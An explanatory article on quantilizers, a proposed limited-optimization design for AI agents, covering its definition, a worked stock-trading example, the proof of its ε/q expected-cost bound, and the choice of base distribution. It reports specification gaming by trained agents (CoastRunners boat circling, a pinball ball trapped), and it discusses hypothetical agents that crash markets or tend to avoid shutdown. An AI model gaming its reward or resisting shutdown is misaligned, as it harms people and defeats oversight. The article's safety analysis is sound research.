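# The quantilizer's bound on expected cost and its dependence on a trusted base distribution

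## What a quantilizer is and what problem it answers

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that ranks its available actions by a score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and draws one action at random from that fraction, favouring actions that are common under some ordinary way of behaving. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed it in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that always take the top-scoring action. Whatever harms the score leaves out, the agent's expected harm is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times that of the ordinary behaviour. This guarantee gives little protection if the ordinary behaviour is dangerous.

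### Why maximizing an imperfect score goes wrong

AI researchers commonly model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability, so a bet that pays $100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $10. An expected utility maximizer calculates the expected utility of each action and takes the action with the highest.

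People have to write an agent's utility function, and they will leave things out. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer built to win money on the stock market, whose utility function contains nothing about market crashes. Suppose the agent works out that it could profit by betting on falling prices and then setting off a crash with a flood of sell orders. This plan ranks first because the profit counts towards the agent's utility and everybody else's ruined savings do not. The agent carries it out, correctly solving the problem its designers wrote down.

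The agent optimizes a score called the proxy utility, U. The true utility, V, measures what the designers want. The cost, c, is the harm that U leaves out. It is never negative, and nobody knows it in advance; if the designers did, they could include it in U. In the simplest case, V = U − c. For the trading agent, U is profit and c is the damage from the crash.

Real systems have done milder versions of this. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly to hit the same boost instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures that were evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over. Carey also built three test environments in which the proxy differed from the true goal, and trained an agent on each proxy by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward).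 In the pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing there. In all three environments, the trained agent scored high on the proxy and low on the true goal.

Maximizing a proxy U can go wrong even if U tracks V closely in nearly every case anyone has looked at, because a maximizer doesn't sample typical cases. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Taylor (2016), in *Another view of quantilizers*, illustrates this with a paperclip factory. A factory's output usually goes along with its usefulness to its owner, but a factory with an extremely high output is probably bad for the owner. Taylor explains that U may overestimate V only slightly on average over the actions people ordinarily take. An action that people almost never take contributes almost nothing to that average, so U can be wildly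 wrong about it without anyone noticing. A maximizer picks the action with the highest score, and a gross overestimate is one of the easiest ways for an action to get that score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure in place of the goal depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the two, that is, on how common very large errors are. If the errors are long-tailed, optimizing the measure can work against the goal.

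### The definition

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a quantile and an ordering over outputs (Jermyn 2022, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*). The base distribution, written γ, gives each action a probability. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The quantile q is a number above 0 and at most 1. The ordering here comes from the proxy utility.

To build a q-quantilizer, sort the actions from the highest proxy utility to the lowest and go down the list, adding up their probabilities under γ, until the running total reaches q. Call the action at which this happens the threshold action. The quantilizer then chooses each action a with the following probability:

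- γ(a)/q, if a stands above the threshold action;
- whatever is left over to make the probabilities sum to 1, if a is the threshold action;
- 0, if a stands below it.

The part of the list that is kept has a total probability of q, so dividing by q rescales it to 1. The threshold action needs its own rule because the running total rarely lands exactly on q, so usually only part of that action's probability fits inside the top fraction. Carey notes that the order of actions tied on proxy utility is arbitrary.

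With q = 1, nothing drops off the list and the division changes nothing, so the quantilizer draws from γ and is an imitator. As q shrinks towards 0, fewer actions survive, until only the one with the highest proxy utility is left. Even then, unlike a true maximizer, the quantilizer can only choose among actions to which γ gives some probability. If human traders never break into an exchange's computers, and γ reflects this, no value of q will make a quantilizer do it, however profitable the break-in would be.

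### Ten trading plans

The table below applies the definition to the stock-market agent, with invented figures. The agent has ten plans to choose from. The proxy utility of a plan is its expected profit in thousands of dollars, and γ is the share of human traders who would pick it. The imitator's probabilities are the γ column.

| Plan | Proxy utility U | γ (imitator) | Running total of γ | 0.2-quantilizer | Maximizer |
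|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set off a crash and profit from it | 90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Trade on a new earnings forecast | 20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Buy neglected small firms | 15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exploit price gaps between exchanges | 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Follow recent price trends | 9 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 7 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy government bonds | 4 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
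| Hold cash | 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy newspaper tips | −2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy long-shot options | −10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The first three plans have a combined probability of 0.15 under γ, which is less than 0.2, so all three are above the threshold. The quantilizer's column gives their probabilities divided by 0.2, which are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50. The fourth plan raises the running total to 0.25, past 0.2, so it is the threshold action. Only 0.05 of its 0.10 fits inside the top fifth, so the quantilizer gives it a probability of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, which brings the sum to 1. The remaining six plans get zero.

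An agent's expected profit is the sum, over all plans, of the plan's proxy utility times the probability that the agent picks it. This comes to 6,950 dollars for the imitator, 19,000 for the 0.2-quantilizer and 90,000 for the maximizer, so the maximizer does best by far when judged by the proxy alone.

Now suppose the crash does a million dollars of damage to other people, and the other nine plans do none. The imitator sets off the crash one time in a hundred, so its expected cost is 10,000 dollars. The quantilizer does so one time in twenty, for an expected cost of 50,000, and the maximizer does so every time, for an expected cost of a million. Subtracting these costs from expected profit leaves the imitator with an expected net loss of about 3,000 dollars, the quantilizer 31,000 and the maximizer 910,000. The quantilizer avoids most of the maximizer's damage, but measured by V, it does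 worse than copying the traders.

That result comes from the base distribution, in which a high proportion of traders, one in a hundred, are willing to crash the market. If the figure is instead one in ten thousand, with the freed probability going to the index fund and q unchanged, the quantilizer's chance of causing the crash falls to one in two thousand. Its expected profit is then about 15,100 dollars and its expected cost 500, for an expected net gain of about 14,600. The imitator's expected net gain is roughly 6,000 dollars, and the maximizer still loses 910,000.

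The second version also illustrates Taylor's point about averages. Over the plans that these traders choose, the proxy overestimates true utility by only 100 dollars on average, because it is wrong by a million dollars one time in ten thousand. A designer who checked the proxy against ordinary trading would think it excellent, but the maximizer would still choose the one plan that the proxy overestimates by a million dollars.

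A low enough q turns the quantilizer into a maximizer. In the table as printed, only the first two plans remain when q = 0.05, and the agent sets off the crash one time in five. When q = 0.01, only the crash remains, so the quantilizer always sets it off, as the maximizer does.

The agent picks at random because the designer of a real agent doesn't know which plans are harmful. In this table, an agent that always chose a plan a little below the top, such as buying neglected small firms, would do well and avoid the crash, but only because the table shows where the harm is. If the hidden harm were in the small-firms plan instead, that agent would choose it ten times as often as human traders do, and its expected cost would be ten times theirs. The quantilizer would choose it five times as often. Choosing at random in proportion to γ keeps any one plan from becoming much more common than it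 is among human traders.

Because the quantilizer chooses at random, an observer who sees only the one plan it chose cannot tell what kind of agent picked it. One time in twenty the 0.2-quantilizer sets off the crash, as the maximizer would, and most of the time it does something an ordinary trader might have done.

### Probability ratio and KL divergence

Two measures of how far an agent has moved from its base distribution come up repeatedly below. Both apply to any policy (a rule, usually written π, that assigns probabilities to actions).

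The probability ratio of an action is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the base distribution. For the crash, the 0.2-quantilizer's ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5, while the maximizer's is 100. The quantilizer's ratio is also 5 for the second and third plans, 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 for the threshold plan, and 0 for the discarded plans. None of its ratios exceeds 5, which is 1/q. Carey proves that a q-quantilizer is never more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to choose any given action.

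Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence combines all these ratios into one number. It is the average of their natural logarithms, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action, and is measured in nats. The 0.2-quantilizer picks a plan with a ratio of 5 (logarithm about 1.61) three quarters of the time and the plan with a ratio of 2.5 (logarithm about 0.92) a quarter of the time, so its KL divergence is 1.44 nats. An imitator has a KL divergence of 0, because all its ratios are 1, and the maximizer in the table has one of 4.61.

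The largest ratio depends on the single action whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor, whereas KL divergence is an average over the policy's actions. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence from the base distribution and still make some rare action thousands of times more likely. KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the usual way to keep a trained model close to a base policy, penalizes the average.

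### Where the idea came from

Taylor posted a first account of quantilizers on a research forum on 28 September 2015, according to the list of posts in *Quantilization*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong. MIRI announced the full paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, that November. The paper appeared at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI-16, a major AI conference. The dblp bibliographic record *AAAI Workshop* places the workshop in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016.

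MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, an older idea in which an agent settles for any action that reaches some minimum expected utility. A well-known problem with satisficing is that the agent might build a maximizer to do the task, since that is an excellent way to reach the minimum. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this problem if the base distribution γ gives such delegation a tiny probability. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer would be at most five times as likely to delegate as an agent sampling from γ, so the probability would still be tiny. The same reasoning applies to MIRI's example of an agent that is supposed to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness first.

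This defence relies heavily on γ. Few doctors would consider infecting patients to improve a cancer statistic, so a base distribution drawn from doctors makes that plan very unlikely. But software engineers routinely hand problems to optimizers, so a γ modelled on them would not make delegation to a maximizer very unlikely, and a quantilizer built on it would have no particular tendency to avoid delegating.

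The LessWrong entry, last edited in December 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too harsh for the selection rule, since the table above needed only a sorted list and some division, but it is a fairer comment on the base distribution. Jermyn requires a distribution that one can sample from many times without ever getting a bad output, and, as he says, nobody knows how to write one down explicitly. He describes training a generative model on human actions instead.

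## Stating and proving the bound on expected cost

Let ε be the expected cost of an action drawn from the base distribution γ. A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ε/q for every nonnegative cost function. In MIRI's examples, an agent that samples from the top 10% of actions has at most 10 times the expected cost of γ, and one that samples from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

### The proof

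The proof first bounds the probability of each action, then adds up the costs. If π(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a, then π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action.

The quantilizer gives each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Actions above the threshold get exactly γ(a)/q, and those below it get 0. For the threshold action, let S be the total probability under γ of all the actions above it. Those actions take up S/q of the quantilizer's probability, which leaves (q − S)/q for the threshold action. The running total under γ reaches q at the threshold action, so that action's own probability under γ must be at least q − S. The quantilizer therefore gives it a probability of at most γ(a)/q.

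Now take any cost function c that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum over all actions of π(a) × c(a). Replace each π(a) with γ(a)/q, which is at least as large. Since no cost is negative, the sum can only stay the same or grow:

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a) = ε/q.

In the trading example, ε is 10,000 dollars, so with q = 0.2 the bound is 50,000 dollars, which is exactly the quantilizer's expected cost. The expected cost is often lower than the bound. Suppose the crash is harmless, and exploiting price gaps between exchanges does 100,000 dollars of hidden damage each time. A tenth of traders do this, so ε is still 10,000 dollars. But the quantilizer picks this plan, the threshold plan, only a quarter of the time, so its expected cost is 25,000 dollars. If the harm comes from buying an index fund, the quantilizer's expected cost is zero, because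 it never buys one.

### The version for events

If a cost function assigns 1 to the actions in an event and 0 to all others, the expected cost is the probability of that event. So an event with probability p under γ has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer. When q = 0.01, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under γ has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance under the quantilizer.

The event can also depend on what happens after the agent acts. In that case, c(a) is the probability that the event follows action a, and the same inequality applies.

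The event version is often easier to use than the version for averages, since "the agent causes a loss of more than a million dollars" is an event. A loss above any given size is at most 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under γ. However, the bound does not limit the size of the loss. If γ has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, the quantilizer's chance of causing it may be 1/q times as large.

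The bound is also uninformative for any event whose base probability p is at least q, because p/q is then at least 1 and no probability exceeds 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do with certainty anything that one person in a hundred would do.

### Why nobody can improve the bound

The bound of ε/q cannot be lowered without further assumptions, because some cost functions reach it. Suppose the kept actions have a total probability of exactly q under γ, and that each has a cost of ε/q while every other action has a cost of zero. An agent sampling from γ picks a costly action with probability q, so its expected cost is q × ε/q = ε. The quantilizer always picks a costly action, so its expected cost is ε/q.

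When only part of the threshold action fits into the top fraction, the bound still holds with equality if all the cost is on actions above the threshold, since each of these has a probability ratio of exactly 1/q. One such action is enough. If the only harmful plan in the trading example is to trade on a new earnings forecast, and it does 250,000 dollars of damage, then ε is 0.04 × 250,000 = 10,000 dollars and the quantilizer's expected cost is 0.20 × 250,000 = 50,000 dollars.

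If cost is independent of the ranking, the quantilizer's expected cost is only ε. It rises towards ε/q as the harmful actions become concentrated near the top. Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect some of this concentration, since actions that the proxy overrates tend to rank high, so the worst case should be taken seriously.

### Why the quantilizer is the best strategy under this bound

Many other strategies satisfy the same bound, including an imitator, whose expected cost is ε. The reason to prefer the q-quantilizer is that, by Taylor's optimality theorem, it has the highest expected proxy utility among all strategies whose expected cost is at most ε/q for every non-negative cost function with expectation ε under γ.

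The first half of the proof shows that a strategy satisfying the bound for every cost function must give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Suppose instead that a strategy picks some action a with probability greater than γ(a)/q. Let the cost function assign ε/γ(a) to a and zero to every other action. The expected cost under γ is then ε, but the strategy's expected cost is more than ε/q, which violates the bound.

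The adversary can make the cost of an action that γ never takes as large as they like without changing ε, so a strategy that gives such an action any probability has no bound on its expected cost. Carey proves this as the second part of a theorem on the quantilizer's optimality.

The second half of the proof finds the strategy with the highest expected proxy utility among those that assign each action a at most probability γ(a)/q. This strategy is the quantilizer, which gives the action with the highest proxy utility as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next best action, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

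To check this with algebra, let u be the proxy utility of the threshold action, and let σ be any other strategy that respects the cap. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting u from every utility doesn't change the difference between the two strategies:

(expected U under π) − (expected U under σ) = Σ (π(a) − σ(a)) × (U(a) − u).

Above the threshold, π(a) is as large as the cap allows, so neither bracket is negative. Below the threshold, π(a) is zero and U(a) is at most u, so neither bracket is positive. The term for the threshold action is zero because its second bracket is zero. No term in the sum is negative, so σ cannot do better than π.

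In the trading example, an agent could usually imitate the traders but maximize with a small probability. It can maximize about 4% of the time while keeping the crash at no more than five times its ordinary probability. It then has the same worst-case expected cost as the 0.2-quantilizer, but its expected profit is about 10,300 dollars, compared with the quantilizer's 19,000. The quantilizer earns more because it raises the probability of several good plans, while the mixture puts all its added probability on one.

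Strategies that always choose one action have a much weaker guarantee. If an agent always takes action a, its probability ratio for that action is 1/γ(a), which is enormous when there are so many possible actions that each is very improbable under γ. Carey points out that this includes any algorithm that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations. Adding an imitation term makes the chosen action look more ordinary, but the agent still takes it every time. As the number of actions approaches a continuum, the possible loss has no limit.

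The theorem concerns proxy utility, and a strategy with a lower proxy score can easily have a higher true utility V. In the trading example, anyone who knew about the crash could rule it out. The quantilizer is the best choice for someone who knows γ and U but nothing about c except that it is never negative and has a small average under γ.

### What the proof needs and what it does not

The bound on expected cost rests on four conditions:

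- No action has a negative cost.
- The cost depends only on the action, whoever takes it. If a human trader would abandon a plan on seeing prices collapse, and the agent would carry on, the two are taking different actions, and the trader's record gives no estimate of the agent's cost.
- ε is the expected cost under the same distribution γ from which the agent draws.
- The agent makes one draw, in which no action's probability exceeds γ(a)/q. An agent that draws repeatedly can compound its probability ratios.

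The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is, where it comes from or which actions carry it. It doesn't depend on the proxy utility either. A designer could rank the actions at random, or even put the most harmful ones first, and the expected cost would still be at most ε/q. But the agent needs a good proxy to be worth running. With a random ranking it would be no more useful than an imitator, and with the most harmful actions first it could have up to 1/q times an imitator's expected cost and might achieve nothing in return.

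The bound holds for any reweighting of γ, even one that doesn't rank the actions, as Jeremy Gillen (2023) proves in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*. Each action gets a weight of zero or more, and its new probability is γ(a) times that weight, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If q is the average weight under γ divided by the largest weight, the expected cost is at most ε/q, by the same argument as before. A quantilizer gives weight 1 to the top fraction of actions and weight 0 to the rest, so this q is the usual one. An agent that gives weight 1 to the better half of actions and weight 0.5 to the others has an average weight of 0.75, so its expected cost is at most (4/3)ε.

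So an agent can satisfy the bound without being a quantilizer, but it gets less expected proxy utility for the same level of protection.

### When the proxy can be wrong in both directions

The easiest condition to overlook is that cost is never negative, which means the proxy can overstate an action's true utility but never understate it. Carey examines what happens without this condition, in a setting where true utility is V = U + I. Here U is the proxy and I, the *implicit reward*, is everything the designer left out, good or bad. In the simplest case, the designer left out only harms, and I = −c.

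Carey assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −k under γ, and calls such demonstrations *k-adequate*. The rationale is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to demonstrate it properly. The best guarantee now depends on how large the implicit reward can be. In the table, b is a limit on the implicit reward of any single action, and "expected U" is the expected proxy utility of that row's strategy.

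| Implicit reward of each action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Lowest possible expected V |
|---|---|---|
| At most b | A quantilizer | Expected U − k/q − (1/q − 1) × b |
| At least −b | Maximizer or imitator, whichever guarantee is higher | Highest U − b for the maximizer; expected U − k for the imitator |
| No limit either way | Imitator | Expected U − k |

The quantilizer is well suited to omitted rewards with an upper limit. Since I is never more than b, the shortfall b − I is never negative, so the bound on cost applies with b − I as the cost. The average of b − I is at most b + k under γ, so it is at most (b + k)/q under the quantilizer. Rearranging gives the formula in the table. Setting b to zero removes the last term and leaves the ordinary bound, with k in place of ε.

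The last term can be large. In the trading example, k is 10,000 dollars and q is 0.2, so with b = 0 the quantilizer is guaranteed at least 19,000 − 50,000 = −31,000 dollars in expectation, which is exactly its result. If plans can also bring uncounted benefits of up to 5,000 dollars each, the floor drops by another 20,000, to −51,000. This worst case arises if the crash does 1,495,000 dollars of damage and each of the other nine plans does 5,000 dollars of good. The average effect of ordinary trading is still a loss of 10,000 dollars, because the small benefits offset part of the damage. The quantilizer causes the crash five times as often, but the benefits don't increase in proportion.

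Suppose no omitted harm can exceed b, but omitted benefits can be arbitrarily large. A maximizer is then guaranteed at least the highest available U minus b, and an imitator is guaranteed at least its expected U minus k. A quantilizer that drops any action is guaranteed only its own expected U minus b, which is worse than the maximizer's guarantee. The dropped action may have an omitted benefit large enough to keep the average omitted reward under γ at −k even if every action the quantilizer keeps does the maximum harm.

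With k still at 10,000 dollars, an imitator in the trading example is guaranteed at least about −3,000 dollars. If no plan can do more than 20,000 dollars of uncounted harm, the maximizer is guaranteed at least 70,000 dollars and the quantilizer at least −1,000. If the limit on harm is a million dollars, those guarantees fall to −910,000 and −981,000, so imitation is by far the safest choice. The maximizer and the imitator have equal guarantees when the limit is about 93,000 dollars.

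Carey's theorem for this case is too strong as printed. It states that every strategy's worst case is no better than the maximizer's guarantee and no better than the imitator's. This is false when the limit is 20,000 dollars, because the maximizer's guarantee is then well above the imitator's. The proof shows that any strategy's worst case is at most a weighted average of the two, so no strategy can beat the better of the two guarantees. This is enough to support Carey's conclusion that quantilization is the wrong tool here.

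When omitted rewards have no limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Suppose ordinary people choose between two actions half the time each, and one has an omitted harm of M while the other has an omitted benefit of M. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. An agent that picks the harmful action 51% of the time has an expected loss of 0.02 × M, which can be arbitrarily large because M has no limit. Any departure from γ makes some action more common and another less common, so the same construction always works.

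These results are a problem for quantilizers because real actions have side effects in both directions, and Carey's condition uses k to limit only the *net* omission under γ, in which good side effects can cancel out bad ones. The problem disappears if you can limit the *gross* overestimate instead. Let the cost of an action be U − V wherever the proxy overrates it, and zero everywhere else. This cost is never negative, so the original proof applies, and the quantilizer's expected V is at least its expected U minus ε/q, however badly the proxy underrates other actions. Gillen similarly notes that if you know a limit on the average distance between the proxy and the true utility, the best strategy is always a quantilizer.

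An estimate of ε should therefore add up the harms without subtracting the benefits, which may make it much larger. According to MIRI, Taylor shows that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. Counting only the harms in such a setting would give a correct but perhaps useless bound. The quantilizer is better suited to narrow tasks in which the designer has left out mainly harms, as in Carey's pinball game, where the only omission is a penalty for trapping the ball.

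### Why not discard the very top as well?

It seems odd for a quantilizer to keep the highest-scoring actions if they are the most suspicious. Alex Altair raised this in a 2023 forum question, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* Why not sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or always take the action at the 99th percentile?

If you know nothing about where the harm is, excluding the top actions raises the worst-case expected cost and lowers expected proxy utility. A 0.1-quantilizer has a largest probability ratio of 10. An agent that samples between the 90th and 99th percentiles draws from only 9% of γ, so its largest ratio is about 11.1. Sampling from the 89th to the 99th percentile would bring the ratio back to 10 and give the same guarantee as the quantilizer, but with lower expected proxy utility. Always taking the 99th-percentile action is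 much riskier, as with the agent that always bought neglected small firms.

In the trading example, an agent that skips the crash and still respects the cap of 5 has an expected profit of 15,100 dollars instead of 19,000. Giving up the 3,900 dollars is worthwhile if the harm comes from the crash, but if it comes from buying neglected small firms, the agent does as much damage as the quantilizer.

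Many people expect the harm to be at the top, because overestimates collect there. The quantilizer's theorem doesn't use this extra knowledge about the proxy's error, but with enough of it, cutting off the top can be right. One reply to Altair accepts the cut for tasks such as stacking blocks, where most of the disastrous risk comes from edge cases at the 99.99th percentile and a 99th-percentile action is good enough. The cut helps much less with a task like curing cancer, where the agent has to do something that people ordinarily don't. Skipping the top 1% raises the general bound only modestly, from 10ε to 11.1ε, and removes all the harm that lies in the skipped part.

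In Gillen's more formal version, the agent has a probability distribution for the true value of each plan instead of a single proxy score. Tests on ordinary plans show that this distribution usually gives the true value a high probability. When a plan's value is very uncertain, the true value could be far below the estimate without contradicting the tests. The strategy with the best guarantee may therefore leave out the highest-scoring plans if their estimates are too noisy. Gillen shows this only in toy examples with an invented limit on the error.

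A designer who knows the whole distribution of the errors can go further. The *AISC team report* (2023), from the remote research programme AI Safety Camp, works through several cases. In one, each action's error follows a bell curve, but the width of the curve varies at random from action to action. A very high proxy score then mostly indicates an action with a wide error curve. The expected true value is highest for actions with modest positive scores and falls back towards the average as the score rises further, so skipping the highest-scoring actions is right in this case.

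Cutting off the highest scores isn't right for every known error. The team also tried a family of distributions ranging from light-tailed to heavy-tailed, where heavy-tailed means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In most of these, the expected true value kept growing with the proxy score, so the highest score was the best choice. The exceptions were errors whose tail was heavier than that of the true values and fell no faster than an exponential. This fits the dependence on the tail of the errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove. When the team combined several sources of error with different averages, the expected true value also dipped and recovered at intermediate scores, so cutting off the top would have missed some of the bad regions.

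An agent with correct beliefs about the errors has no reason to quantilize or to randomize. It should take the action with the highest expected true utility, given its proxy score. But correct beliefs are hard to get. According to the reply to Altair that proposes this calculation, the answer is sometimes quite sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions. The AI Safety Camp team found that mistaken beliefs can bring Goodhart's law back, because the agent is again maximizing an estimate. A quantilizer gives up the gains from knowing about the errors, but its bound still holds when the designer is wrong about where they are.

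## Choosing the base distribution and estimating its cost

The bound ε/q gives no protection if the base distribution's expected cost ε is large, so most of the safety case for a quantilizer consists of justifying its base distribution.

The trusted distribution, τ, is behaviour that somebody vouches for, such as that of careful human traders. Sometimes γ is the same as τ, but usually it is only an approximation, and its errors carry over into the bound. The main candidates for γ ask the designer to trust quite different things:

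| Base distribution | What you have to trust | Grounds for trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human actions | The people, and the match between their situation and the agent's | A track record with known consequences |
| A model trained on the record | All of the above, plus the model's accuracy on rare actions | Comparisons between the model and the people |
| A language model prompted to act as a careful person | The text it learned from, and its response to the prompt | Samples of its output |
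| A uniform distribution over actions | That harmful actions are a tiny share of the list | None, unless someone has counted them |

### Recorded human actions

The most literal way to weight actions by how likely a human is to take them is to record what people do and sample from the record. There is more reason to trust this base than any other, because the recorded actions have already had their consequences. A firm that has employed careful traders for ten years knows roughly what their trading cost other people, at least where the damage came to light.

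The record has to be complete, though. If the firm deletes a trader's file after firing them for recklessness, an estimate of ε from the remaining files will be too low. The recorded situations also have to match those the quantilizer will face, since an order that did no harm in a quiet market may do a lot in a panic.

Matching situations is hard because people rarely face exactly the same decision many times. Suppose the firm has 1,000 recorded actions for one kind of decision. Each has a probability of 0.001, so a 0.01-quantilizer chooses among the ten with the highest proxy utility. If one of those ten was a one-time disaster, the agent repeats it one time in ten, but somebody can read all ten before the agent runs. Most decisions have few recorded precedents or none, so designers need a γ that covers new situations.

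### A uniform distribution

A uniform distribution gives every available action the same probability in any situation, and the designer doesn't have to trust a demonstrator. In the trading example, it gives each of the ten plans a probability of 0.1, so the crash is ten times as likely as it was among the traders. That raises ε from 10,000 to 100,000 dollars. A 0.2-quantilizer now chooses evenly between the two highest-scoring plans and sets off the crash half the time.

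These figures depend on how the designer writes the list, even if the market and the agent's abilities stay the same. If the designer splits the index-fund plan into 91 slightly different versions, there are 100 plans and the crash has a probability of 1%. If the designer instead lists 91 ways of causing a crash, the probability is 91%.

A uniform base distribution works even less well for longer plans. Suppose a plan has 50 steps with ten options at each, and making an honest profit requires getting 12 particular steps right. Only one uniformly drawn plan in 10¹² succeeds, so q has to be about 10⁻¹² for the quantilizer to succeed reliably. The bound then puts no useful limit on the probability of any event whose base probability is above 10⁻¹², which includes any harm that requires fewer than 12 particular steps. If the base distribution is the behavior of human traders, perhaps a tenth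 of draws are already good, and q can be 0.1.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a result that supports the same conclusion. They study which options an agent tends to choose across many possible utility functions. Their quantilizer works like the one defined earlier, except that options tied at the threshold share the leftover probability in proportion to their base probabilities, so ties need no arbitrary ordering. The agent chooses from a finite set C of options. Each option is a lottery that assigns a probability to each of d possible outcomes, and a utility function is a list of d numbers, one for each outcome.

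Let A and B be two groups of options in C. The theorem assumes that:

- the base distribution is uniform over C;
- B contains n copies of A, meaning that there are n different ways of swapping outcomes in pairs, each of which turns A into some part of B;
- each of these swaps leaves C as a whole unchanged, and leaves the copies made by the other swaps unchanged.

Shuffling any utility function's numbers among the outcomes in every possible way gives a set of utility functions. By the theorem, this set contains at least n times as many functions that make the quantilizer more likely to choose from B than from A as functions that make it less likely.

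In one example, Pac-Man can either die to a ghost immediately or stay alive and eventually get a cherry or an apple. Let A be death and B the two fruits. B contains two copies of A, because the ghost can swap places with either fruit. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A 0.5-quantilizer with a uniform base picks the best outcome two thirds of the time and the second best one third of the time. It is therefore more likely to choose death than fruit in the two assignments where death scores 10, and more likely to choose fruit in the other four. A maximizer also chooses death in two assignments and fruit in four.

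The number n doesn't depend on q, and Turner and Tadepalli obtain the same n for maximizers. Staying alive is harmless in Pac-Man, but it is analogous to an agent avoiding shutdown, which is less harmless. An agent that its operators have switched off can reach one outcome, while an agent that keeps running can reach many. Turner and Tadepalli call moving towards the larger set power-seeking. MIRI hopes that a quantilizer will be less likely to seize control of resources if such plans are bizarre under γ, but a uniform γ gives every plan the same probability, so none counts as bizarre.

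The theorem counts utility functions, and designers don't choose these at random, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular agent will resist being switched off. It also covers only uniform bases. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that it extends to any base in which every option in B is at least as probable as every option in A. A base modelled on people who rarely defy their employers would not meet this condition if B consists of ways to avoid being switched off, so even if the conjecture is true, it gives no reason to expect a quantilizer with that base to tend to resist being switched off.

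### Estimating ε

The simplest way to estimate ε is to draw many actions from γ and average the harm they do. Someone has to recognize that harm, which is hard, though easier than listing it in advance. They can look up what happened after a recorded action, but if a model proposed the action, they have to carry it out or judge what it would do.

Averaging the costs of actions sampled from the base distribution estimates ε well when costs are small. If every cost is between 0 and 100, an estimate from 10,000 draws has a standard error of at most 0.5. The estimate is much less reliable when some costs are rare and very large. Suppose one action in a million does harm worth 1,000,000, which adds 1 to ε. The estimate is still correct on average, but the chance that 10,000 draws all miss such an action is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%, and then the estimate leaves out its harm. In the remaining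 1% of cases, drawing it once adds 1,000,000/10,000 = 100 to the estimate, a hundred times too much.

If N draws show no instance of a harm, then with 95% confidence its probability is below about 3/N, because a more common harm would show up at least once in more than 95% of such samples. So 10,000 draws without the harm put its probability below about 0.0003, but a 0.01-quantilizer could still cause it up to 3% of the time. Lowering a q-quantilizer's limit to x takes about 3/(q × x) draws without the harm, which is 3 million for q = 0.01 and a limit of one in 10,000.

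Turning this into a limit on ε requires a limit on how large the harm can be. If the harm can't exceed 1,000,000, the 10,000 clean draws show that it adds at most 300 to ε, when the true figure is 1. If nobody can say how large the harm might be, the draws put no upper limit on ε. The quantilizer's guarantee only needs the average cost under γ to be finite, but anyone estimating that average from samples also needs an upper limit on the cost. A reply beneath *Quantilizers and Generative Models* mistakenly claims that the guarantee itself disappears when the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn answers that he doubts any useful limit exists.

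Testers who can compute γ's probabilities, as they can for a language model, can also search for harmful outputs deliberately, multiply each one's probability by its cost, and add up the results. An output with a probability of one in a million and a cost of 1,000,000 then adds 1 to the total, even if it never appears in a random sample. However, this only gives a lower limit on ε, since the search may have missed worse outputs.

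Human demonstrators can also provide evidence about disasters that have never happened, because they take care to avoid them. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) builds on the idea that this care might distinguish catastrophic actions from merely undesirable ones. Its test environment is a grid where the agent chooses a direction and a level of carefulness c for each move. The move goes in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c) and carries a penalty proportional to c.

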